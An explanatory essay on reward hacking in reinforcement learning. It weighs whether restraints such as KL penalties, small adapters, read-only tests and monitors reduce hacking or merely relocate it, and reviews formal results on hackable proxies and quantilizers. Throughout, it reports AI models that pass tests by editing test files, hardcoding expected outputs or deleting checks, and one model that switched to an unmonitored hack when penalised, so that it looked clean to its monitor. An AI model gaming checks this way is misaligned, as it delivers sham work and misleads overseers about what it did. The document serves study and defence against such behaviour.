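# Limiting what a reward signal can change: does it reduce reward hacking or move it elsewhere?

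## How a reward changes a system, and where it can be limited

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent acts and receives a number, the reward, that scores what it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that scored well become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, which can have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights.

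Designers can rarely write down a number that measures exactly what they want, so they train on a stand-in, called the proxy reward. The true reward measures what they want, but it is usually unavailable during training. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways the designers do not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting "powerups" instead of following the track.

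Designers can respond to reward hacking by improving the reward, or by leaving it as it is and limiting what it can act on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, covers both approaches. It lists richer rewards and evaluators that change along with the policy, as well as constraints on how far the policy may drift. A reward's optimizable surface is everything the reward can influence, from weights to files on a disk. If designers shrink that surface, the agent may hack less, but it may also hack later or through a route they left open.

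### A coding agent that earns reward for passing tests

Suppose a company trains an agent to fix bugs and gives it one point whenever the project's tests pass. The agent can earn the point by fixing the bug. It can also special-case the tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without computing them. If it has write access, it can edit the tests themselves. The proxy reward is 1 in all three cases, but the true reward is 1 only for the genuine fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues both kinds of cheating in real software tasks, calling them "visible-test overfitting" and "test-oracle tampering".

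Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small version of this situation in which both rewards are easy to compute exactly. The model receives some numbers, say 3, 5 and 7, and a target, say 22, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It can edit both the file that holds the problem, where the expression is left blank, and the file that holds the test. An honest answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model can cheat by changing the target to 15 and submitting 3 + 5 + 7, or by replacing the test with a function that always returns "True". The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes after any edits the model made. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues count an answer as a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

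### From a sampled answer to a change in the weights

The most common training algorithms for language models are policy-gradient methods. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, reduces them to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer that the policy $\pi_\theta$ sampled, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make this answer more likely. The advantage $A$ is a single number for how much better the answer scored than average. The update makes the answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

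A popular family of methods estimates the average reward by sampling several answers to the same prompt, then subtracts that mean from each answer's reward. (The standard version, GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation.) Suppose the coding agent produces four patches for one bug: a correct fix, a patch that special-cases the tests, and two honest attempts that fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.5. Each failed attempt gets an advantage of −0.5, while the correct fix and the special-cased patch both get +0.5, so training reinforces them equally.

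On a harder bug, where only the special-cased patch passes, that patch's advantage is +0.75 and each of the three honest attempts gets −0.25, so the update makes honest attempts less likely. Once all four patches are hacks, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so that prompt does nothing to move the policy back toward honest attempts. This fits what Khalifa and colleagues saw in training, where some models abandoned correct solutions they could already produce.

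An update can only reinforce what the policy samples, so its effect depends heavily on the starting model. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models directly in their environment, and only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which were hacks. After the same reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked in over 96% of its answers.

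### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and designers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts which one people prefer. They usually assume that the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. The reward model then scores new answers during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which includes the coding agent's training, a program checks the answer instead, by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests. Designers can also prompt another language model to judge answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as proxy rewards, since each approximates something the designers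 cannot compute.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on the subject, Lambert says verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. That is plausible for a mathematics problem with a fixed answer key, but much less plausible when the agent can write to the file that checks its work.

### Two standard restraints

RLHF usually includes a restraint on how far the policy may move. Designers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a penalty for drifting away from it:

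$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over answers $y$ that the current policy samples for a prompt $x$, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It grows when the policy favours answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. Lambert shows in the lecture that the best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one.

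The best policy depends strongly on $\beta$. Suppose the starting model edits the tests once in a thousand attempts, which earns 1, and everything else it tries earns 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy edits the tests about 0.7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so about 96% of the time. The same figures would hold for a brilliant, legitimate fix that the starting model found once in a thousand attempts and that also earned 1, because apart from $\beta$ the formula contains only the reward and the starting probability. Ackermann and colleagues accordingly note that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn.

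Developers have split over this trade-off. The KL penalty remained the most popular restraint in RLHF in 2026, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But it is disappearing from the training of agents that use tools over many steps. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large language models, train without it. In a project on terminal agents, his own team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to zero.

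An adapter directly limits how training can change the weights. Designers freeze the original model and train a small set of new weights beside it. In LoRA, the common low-rank kind, a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a constant and only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ change. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 LoRA adapter adjusts 8,192.

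In reinforcement learning, even a very small adapter seems able to hold a large change in behaviour. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that rank-1 adapters matched full training on mathematics problems. Its explanation is that each attempt yields only about one bit of information (it passed or it did not). Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on grade-school word problems by training only 13 numbers. A habit such as "make the test return True" is probably no harder to store than that improvement.

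### Six places to set a limit

The KL penalty and the adapter act at different points between the reward and the agent's behaviour, and there are others.

| Where the limit sits | What designers restrict | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Which policies training may reach | A KL penalty makes it costly to favour patches the starting model would almost never write. |
| Features | What information enters the reward | The score depends on test results and ignores the agent's comments and its own account of its work. |
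| Environment states | What the agent can change | The test files are read-only, so the agent can edit only the solution. |
| Time horizon | How far ahead a reward counts | Each edit earns only the rating it gets at once, so loosening a test gains nothing from a pass ten steps later. |
| Weights | Which parts of the network may change | Training updates a small adapter and leaves the rest of the model frozen. |
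| Samples | Which answers may update which weights | Patches that a monitor flags update nothing, or update only weights that engineers later delete. |

Skalse and colleagues proved that no interesting proxy is safe across all possible policies, so some restriction on policies is hard to avoid in principle. Features can be limited with a whitelist of the only ones the reward may use. In a related approach, *IR$^3$* (2026) splits a reward recovered from a trained model into a "clean" part and a "hacking" part, and one of its methods trains on the clean part alone. A shorter horizon matters only for agents that act over several steps. Lambert explains that an episode in ordinary RLHF is one prompt and one answer. There is therefore no later reward to cut off.

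Each of these limits still leaves some way to hack the reward. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the verifier read-only and separate from the solution file. This stops the coding agent from editing the tests, but if the agent can see them, it can still write code that special-cases them.

### Four results that can look alike

A limit on what the reward can change can reduce hacking while the agent still learns the task. It can delay hacking, so that the same behaviour appears after more training. It can move hacking to another route. It can also reduce all learning, so that hacking falls because the agent is learning less of everything, including the task.

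All four have appeared in Countdown-Code, though mostly from changes to the data, the prompt or the reward rather than from the limits in the table. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the fine-tuning examples, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. When they instead added a strict instruction not to modify the tests, hacking also fell, but the true reward fell to zero.

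In their experiment on contaminated data, they fine-tuned small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In Llama-3.2-3B, cleaner data only delayed hacking, and all three versions ended up hacking at a rate of about 0.8. In Qwen2.5-3B, it had a lasting effect, and the version trained on 5% hacks levelled off at about 0.19, compared with 0.45 or more for the other two.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model penalised for one reward hack switched to another. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in the same environment with a monitor, a classifier that flags suspected hacks, and subtracted reward for every flagged answer. They designed the monitor to recognise only one hack, replacing tests with trivial ones. The model stopped replacing tests and learned to delete the check that each number appears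 only once. It had done this in 1.6% of answers before reinforcement learning and did it in about 26% afterwards. Ward and colleagues point out that someone relying on this monitor might conclude that the model does not hack at all.

In an earlier experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, a reward penalty did work, reducing hacking to below 20% while the true reward kept improving. The two teams used different models, so their results are only roughly comparable, but the most likely reason for the difference is that the earlier penalty applied to every kind of hack the environment allowed.

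### Why the proxy reward cannot tell them apart

A hypothetical agent passes the tests on 80 of 100 tasks, 50 by solving them and 30 by editing the tests. Its designers then limit what the reward signal can change.

| Result | Tests passed | Solved | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Less hacking | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Delayed hacking, early in training | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Delayed hacking, late in training | 80 | 50 | 30 |
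| Relocated hacking | 80 | 50 | 30, now by special-casing |
| Less learning of every kind | 50 | 31 | 19 |

The designers see only the column of tests passed. A drop to 50 could mean that the limit fully succeeded, that a hack has yet to appear, or that the system lost skill. If the score stays at 80, the limit may look as if it did no harm. This column doesn't reveal the extreme cases either. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models that could write to their own evaluator during training ended up hacking in 99.9% and 78.9% of cases, and their real success rates on programming problems fell to 1.2% and 1.9%.

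Telling the results apart requires a measure of true reward that the agent cannot tamper with, such as hidden tests. Failing these tests does not prove that the agent hacked its reward, because code with ordinary bugs fails them too. Khalifa and colleagues therefore used a separate language model to look for copied test values and hardcoded answers, and checked its labels against human ones.

A study also has to count every kind of hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to overwrite the test file in Countdown-Code, but when the researchers moved it to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, it hardcoded the visible test cases instead. On HumanEval, 38% of its passing solutions were hacks, up from 3% before any training, and counting only edited test files would have missed this. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses two detectors for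 this reason. One examines the submitted code, the other looks for edits to the test files, and they can give different results. The count also depends on how a hack is defined. That study counts any edit to the tests as a hack, whatever the outcome, while the Countdown-Code definition excludes cases where the agent edits the tests but also solves the problem.

The comparison also has to hold task skill equal. A model that fails every task has a hack rate of zero if the rate is calculated over all its answers, so Khalifa and colleagues divide by the number of answers that pass the visible tests. Ward and colleagues measure skill separately, on a version of the task where hacking is impossible because there is no test file to rewrite. Neither precaution shows whether a restriction only delays hacking, so researchers also have to keep training well past the point at which the unrestricted agent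 began to hack.

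## Proofs about restricted policies and incomplete rewards

Two lines of mathematical work address whether limiting what an imperfect reward can change makes it safe. Skalse and colleagues asked which sets of policies are free of reward hacks. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied what an agent does to the things its reward leaves out, and whether preventing the agent from changing them helps.

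### When two rewards are hackable

Skalse and colleagues use the standard model of an agent acting over time, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under the true reward and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

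$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on that set.

Some proxies pass this test but are of little interest. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so it never misleads, but it also provides no training signal. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so designers who have one have already specified what they want. The interesting question is whether any other useful proxies pass the test.

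Leaving part of the true reward out of a proxy sometimes makes reward hacking possible. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot gets a higher proxy reward for cleaning the attic alone (true reward 1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2).

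Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value also depends on the exact values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more reward for the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) than for the kitchen alone.

### Returns as weighted visit counts

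The main results depend on a way of rewriting the return. A policy's visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)\Big], \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

The policy and the environment determine the visit counts, and the reward $R$ only weights them, so the return is linear in the visit counts.

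Skalse and colleagues work through an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1", so the agent can stay where it is by choosing its current state. It starts in each state half the time, and $\gamma = 0.5$. An agent that never randomizes has four possible policies. Suppose the true reward is 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 1 for moving from 1 to 0, 1 for staying in 1 and nothing for staying in 0. The proxy is the same, except that it pays 2 for moving from 1 to 0.

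| Policy | Stay in 0 | Move 0 to 1 | Move 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The middle columns are discounted visit counts. Suppose an agent always goes to state 0. If it starts there, it stays forever, which counts as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 stays. If it starts in state 1, it moves once and then stays forever, which counts as 1 move and ½ + ¼ + … = 1 stay. Averaging the two cases gives the first row.

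The proxy gives too much reward for one move, but it is unhackable on these four policies because it doesn't reverse the true reward's ranking of any pair. It does give "always go to 0" and "stay put" the same value, while the true reward gives them different values.

Linearity also restricts which ties are possible. For any reward, the gap between "stay put" and "always go to 1" equals twice the gap between the first two rows plus the gap between the last two. (For the true reward, 2 = 2 × 0.5 + 1.) No reward can close this middle gap and keep the rest of the order, because the other two gaps would have to close too. Skalse and colleagues found the same obstacle by computer, and also found that only 12 of the 24 conceivable strict rankings of these policies can come from any reward.

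### Why large sets of policies always contain a hack

The result is different when the agent may randomize. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region where one can slightly raise or lower any action's probability in any state and remain inside. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but almost nothing about how the environment behaves.

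The proof treats visit counts as coordinates, so each policy is a point. Returns are linear in these coordinates, so the policies with the same true return as a given policy lie on a flat surface through it. Those with the same proxy return lie on another. In the two-state example, the policies fill part of a plane, and these surfaces are straight lines.

If a policy is in the interior of the set, every point close enough to it is also a policy in the set. If the surfaces of constant proxy return and constant true return cross at that policy, they divide its neighbourhood into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy return is higher and the true return lower than at the original policy, so any nearby policy in that wedge forms a hackable pair with it. The rewards can avoid this only if the two surfaces coincide and both returns increase on the same side. Because each reward's surfaces are all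 parallel, rewards that meet this condition at one policy rank all policies the same way.

A little randomness is enough to produce a hack in the two-state example. If the agent follows "always go to 0" but moves to state 1 with 5% probability whenever it is in state 0, its proxy return is about 1.29 and its true return is about 0.76. "Stay put" has a return of 1 on both. Moving from "stay put" to the slightly random policy during training would therefore raise the proxy return by about 29% and lower the true return by about 24%.

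Such pairs can occur even among policies that a competent training algorithm might produce. Skalse and colleagues considered two restricted sets of policies. One contains only policies whose return is within some $\varepsilon > 0$ of the best possible. The other contains only nearly deterministic policies, which in every state choose some action with probability at least $\delta$, for a $\delta$ below 1. Both sets contain an open set, so Theorem 1 applies to both. The pair above is an example of the second case, since both of its policies choose one action at least 95% of the time in each state.

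The theorem establishes only that a bad pair of policies exists. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Training may never go from the better policy to the worse one, or the loss may be negligible. The definition also counts disagreements that hardly matter. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy gives no credit for solving climate change, but the robot is unlikely to find a policy that does so while learning to wash dishes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a pair of reward functions is hackable does not settle whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful.

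### Finite sets of policies, and a correction

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies. Theorem 2 shows that every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. Along the way, some pair of policies must swap places in the ranking, and they must tie just before they swap. The proof stops at the first tie. The altered reward has not reversed any pair, so it is unhackable, but it ties two policies that the true reward separates, so it is not equivalent.

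The two-state example shows this on a smaller scale. Raising the true reward for moving from state 1 to state 0 to 2 gives the proxy in the table, under which "always go to 0" ties with "stay put". Raising it to 3 makes "always go to 0" yield 1.5, while "stay put" still yields 1, so the true and modified rewards are hackable on the same four policies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends these results from imperfect rewards to imperfect models of the environment. It also identifies a condition missing from Theorem 2, which originally required only that two policies have different visit counts. With just two policies, a reward can only rank the first higher, rank the second higher, or tie them, so a proxy that is neither equivalent nor trivial must reverse their order. The same problem arises for any number of policies whose visit counts lie on one straight line, because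 a reward that ties any two of them ties them all. The corrected theorem requires visit counts that do not all lie on a line. The paper treats this as a minor oversight, and the condition is easy to meet in practice.

A guarantee over two policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the policy that is optimal for its repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward, so no hack exists between the two. The guarantee covers the start of training and its ideal end point, but not the policies in between.

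### What the theorems imply for frozen weights

Skalse and colleagues treat a policy as a free choice of probabilities in every state. Neural networks do not allow that free choice, so applying their theorems to frozen weights is an inference.

A small adapter can reach only a small part of the space of possible policies, and that part contains no open set, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it. This is no special advantage of freezing, because the same is true of a language model with every weight in training. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. An unrestricted policy could then set about 100,000 next-token probabilities separately for each of ten billion possible two-token prompts. That is about $10^{15}$ probabilities, a thousand times the number of weights in a trillion-weight model, so even training every weight cannot set them all independently.

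It also does not make hacks unlikely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* re-derives Theorem 1 using gradients, and one step of that argument seems to apply to adapters. At any setting of an adapter's weights, one direction of change raises the true return fastest and another raises the proxy return fastest. Unless these directions match exactly, some small change raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. With two or more trainable parameters, the directions are very unlikely to match at every setting. Even the 13-parameter adapter that Morris and colleagues trained is probably hackable, in this strict sense, under almost any imperfect reward.

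Still, whether a proxy is hackable depends on the shape of the policy family. Skalse and colleagues show this with infinite families that contain no open set. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy returns of 2, 1 and 1. If training can reach A and every random mixture of B and C, the proxy is unhackable, since it ties all the mixtures and ranks A above them. Suppose instead that training can reach mixtures of A with B and of A with C. An even mix of A and C has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 1.5, while a mix of 20% A and 80% B scores 1.2 on both. The proxy is now hackable, because it ranks the mix of A and C higher even though its true return is lower.

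Reducing the number of trainable parameters can make reward hacking worse. Suppose training can adjust only one parameter, which sets how often the coding agent edits the tests instead of attempting an honest fix. This is the straight-line case from the correction, where any reward favours more editing, favours less or makes no difference. A reward for passing tests favours more editing whenever edited tests pass more often than honest attempts do, so training on it would increase the hacking.

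Computers store weights with limited precision, so every adapter offers a finite set of policies. An adapter with thirteen 16-bit weights has about $4 \times 10^{62}$ settings. As long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a line, Theorem 2 guarantees that some interesting proxy is unhackable on all of them. But the proxy in the proof is built from the true reward, which designers do not have, so the theorem gives them no reason to believe that the proxy they already use is safe. With so many policies to keep in order, a very small change to the true reward is probably enough to make two of them tie, which leaves little room for error.

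Freezing weights can still help if it makes the harmful policies unreachable or hard to find. The proofs cannot show whether it does, so the evidence has to come from experiments such as those on low-rank training.

### Rewards that mention only some of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by $L$ attributes that people value, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. Utility $U(s)$ increases with each of them. Limited resources impose a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with each attribute, so once resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$. The proxy depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and increases with each of those. The agent changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as resources allow.

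Their example is a recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two. Ad revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the reward omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes, and score higher, so the world would not yet have settled.

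Suppose utility is the sum of the four attributes, none can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system starts at (1, 1, 5, 5), and the proxy is the sum of the first two. The agent might use up the spare resources first and then draw equally on diversity and well-being:

| State | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 5, 5) | 2 | 12 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 |
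| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Along this path, proxy and utility at first rise together. After (5, 5, 5, 5), the proxy keeps rising but utility falls, and each unit of proxy gained comes with a larger loss of utility. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86. Utility still ends higher than it started, at 14.1 against 12, so an incomplete reward does not necessarily do harm overall. A system that started at (5, 5, 5, 5) would lose almost 6 in utility.

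Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when the harm has no limit. Its condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every attribute it leaves out and every $u$, however low, full optimization is certain to bring utility down to $u$ or below when that attribute's floor is low enough.

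A case with two attributes shows why both the trade-off and the floor matter. Let utility be $x + y$, let the constraint be $e^x + e^y \le 2$, and start at (0, 0) with a proxy that rewards only $x$. The agent can never raise $x$ above about 0.69, but it will push $y$ to its floor for ever smaller gains in $x$. With a floor of −10, utility ends near −9.3, and with a floor of −100, near −99.3. If the constraint is instead $x + y \le 0$, each unit gained in $x$ lowers $y$ by one unit, so utility ends at 0 regardless of the floor. This case violates the compactness condition.

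Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under certain technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute gives less and less utility per unit of resources as it grows. This seems true of many things people value. The theorem holds whatever optimization algorithm the agent uses, so slowing the agent down would only delay the loss.

### Holding the unmentioned attributes still

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy, the reward stays incomplete, but the agent cannot change any attribute that the reward omits. In the example, diversity and well-being stay at 5, which uses up half of the allowed 100, so the agent can raise the first two attributes only to 5 each. The proxy ends at 10 instead of 14.1, but utility ends at 20. With everything else fixed, utility can change only through the attributes included in the reward, so a proxy that scores those correctly cannot rise while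 utility falls.

The remedy reaches the maximum feasible utility of 20 only because the starting point was convenient. From (1, 1, 1, 1), the same rule leads to (7, 7, 1, 1), with a utility of 16, because it holds the last two values at their starting levels even when those levels are low.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this problem by letting the designers change the reward in rounds. In each round, the designers reward the attributes where an extra unit of resources adds the most and the least utility, and hold the rest fixed. From (7, 7, 1, 1), rewarding the first and third attributes leads to (5, 7, 5, 1), and then rewarding the second and fourth leads to (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best state, under standard assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$.

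All of this assumes that someone can list the unmentioned attributes and measure them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge how hard that is for a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes". Even designers who had such a list may not be able to put everything on it into the reward, because rewarding an attribute requires knowing what it is worth relative to everything else, while holding it still requires only noticing when it changes. For example, a company can make its test files read-only without deciding how much an intact test is worth, but it has no similar way to protect the code's behaviour on inputs that nobody thought to test.

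An incomplete list still helps in the example, but less than a complete one. If the designers protect diversity but forget well-being, full optimization leads to about (6.1, 6.1, 5, 0). Utility is 17.2, up from 14.1 without any protection, but well-being still falls to zero.

At the same proxy score, protecting only some attributes can leave utility lower than protecting none. An unprotected system that reaches a score of 12 by drawing equally on diversity and well-being leaves both at 3.7, with a utility of 19.5. If diversity is off limits, reaching the same score lowers well-being, which the designers forgot to protect, to 1.7, and utility is 18.7. A whitelist names what the agent may change, so designers don't need a full list of what to protect. Researchers have tested this approach in simulation.

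Another response is to write a proxy reward that depends on every attribute, even if only crudely. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell overlook such proxies. Cross and colleagues found conditions under which some of these proxies are still catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimization drives the true value to its minimum.

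They also show that one wrong value can be enough for this to happen, using the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. The agent's values match on the first three settings, but it values the collision at 1, so it causes one. If a mechanical lock made the collision setting impossible, the agent would choose the setting people like best, even with its values uncorrected. The lock's designers would still have to know which setting to block.

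Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a fixed proxy must contain to be safe for a very capable agent. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the information needed to identify a single safe outcome. The second is $1/p$, where $p$ is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. If the first factor is 2.3 bits and $p$ is one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or under 300 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for a real coding agent, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

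That estimate depends on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups remain independent of one another. Human preferences are surely more regular, and a reward model can score new answers only because of that regularity. They also leave open when a system is safe if its weights stay frozen after training.

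## Proofs about keeping a policy close to a trusted one

Designers who cannot rule out every reward hack may still be able to limit the damage. They often have a reference policy they trust, such as the recorded behaviour of human experts or a language model before reinforcement learning, and they can require the trained policy to stay close to it. Whether this guarantees a bound on the harm from the proxy's errors depends on how they measure closeness.

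### Sampling from the best of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent with a simple guarantee of this kind. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from what it kept. With $q = 1$, it copies the trusted distribution. As $q$ shrinks, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action the distribution contains.

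Let $D(a)$ be the trusted probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. The kept actions have a total trusted probability of $q$, so making them sum to one multiplies each by $1/q$. Every other action drops to zero. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, and for any harm $c(a) \ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

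Suppose a company's engineers edit the tests in one patch out of a thousand, and each such patch costs the company \$10,000, for an expected harm of \$10 per patch. A coding agent that samples from the top 10% of their patches has an expected harm of at most \$100, and one that samples from the top 1% has at most \$1,000. At the top 0.1% ($q = 0.001$), the bound reaches \$10,000, which allows the agent to edit tests in every patch. The bound holds for every proxy and every assignment of harm, so the company can use it without a correct reward or a list of hacks. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same protection achieves a higher expected proxy reward.

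The protection weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If a coding agent quantilizes each of ten edits separately with $q = 0.5$, a particular combination of edits can become $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely as under the trusted policy. That matters if each edit looks harmless but together they disable a check. Quantilizing whole sequences would limit the increase to a factor of 2, but the agent would have to rank and sample whole sequences.

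The bound also counts harms without subtracting benefits. Suppose half of the trusted actions bring a benefit of 100, the other half bring a loss of 100, and the proxy measures neither effect. Under the trusted distribution, these effects average to zero. If the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer loses 100 every time. This is twice the trusted distribution's average harm of 50, the most the bound allows. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a guarantee on net performance requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate the true reward.

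Carey also trained approximate quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. They beat full optimization of the proxy in all three, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping-robot task. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. It is hard to sample precisely from the top of a distribution with only a few hundred recorded games.

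### How a small KL divergence can allow a large error

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become, whereas a KL penalty acts only on an average of log-ratios. Keeping the top half of a distribution at most doubles any action's probability and gives a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Raising an output's probability from one in a billion under the reference policy to 1% gives a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats, yet makes that output ten million times as likely.

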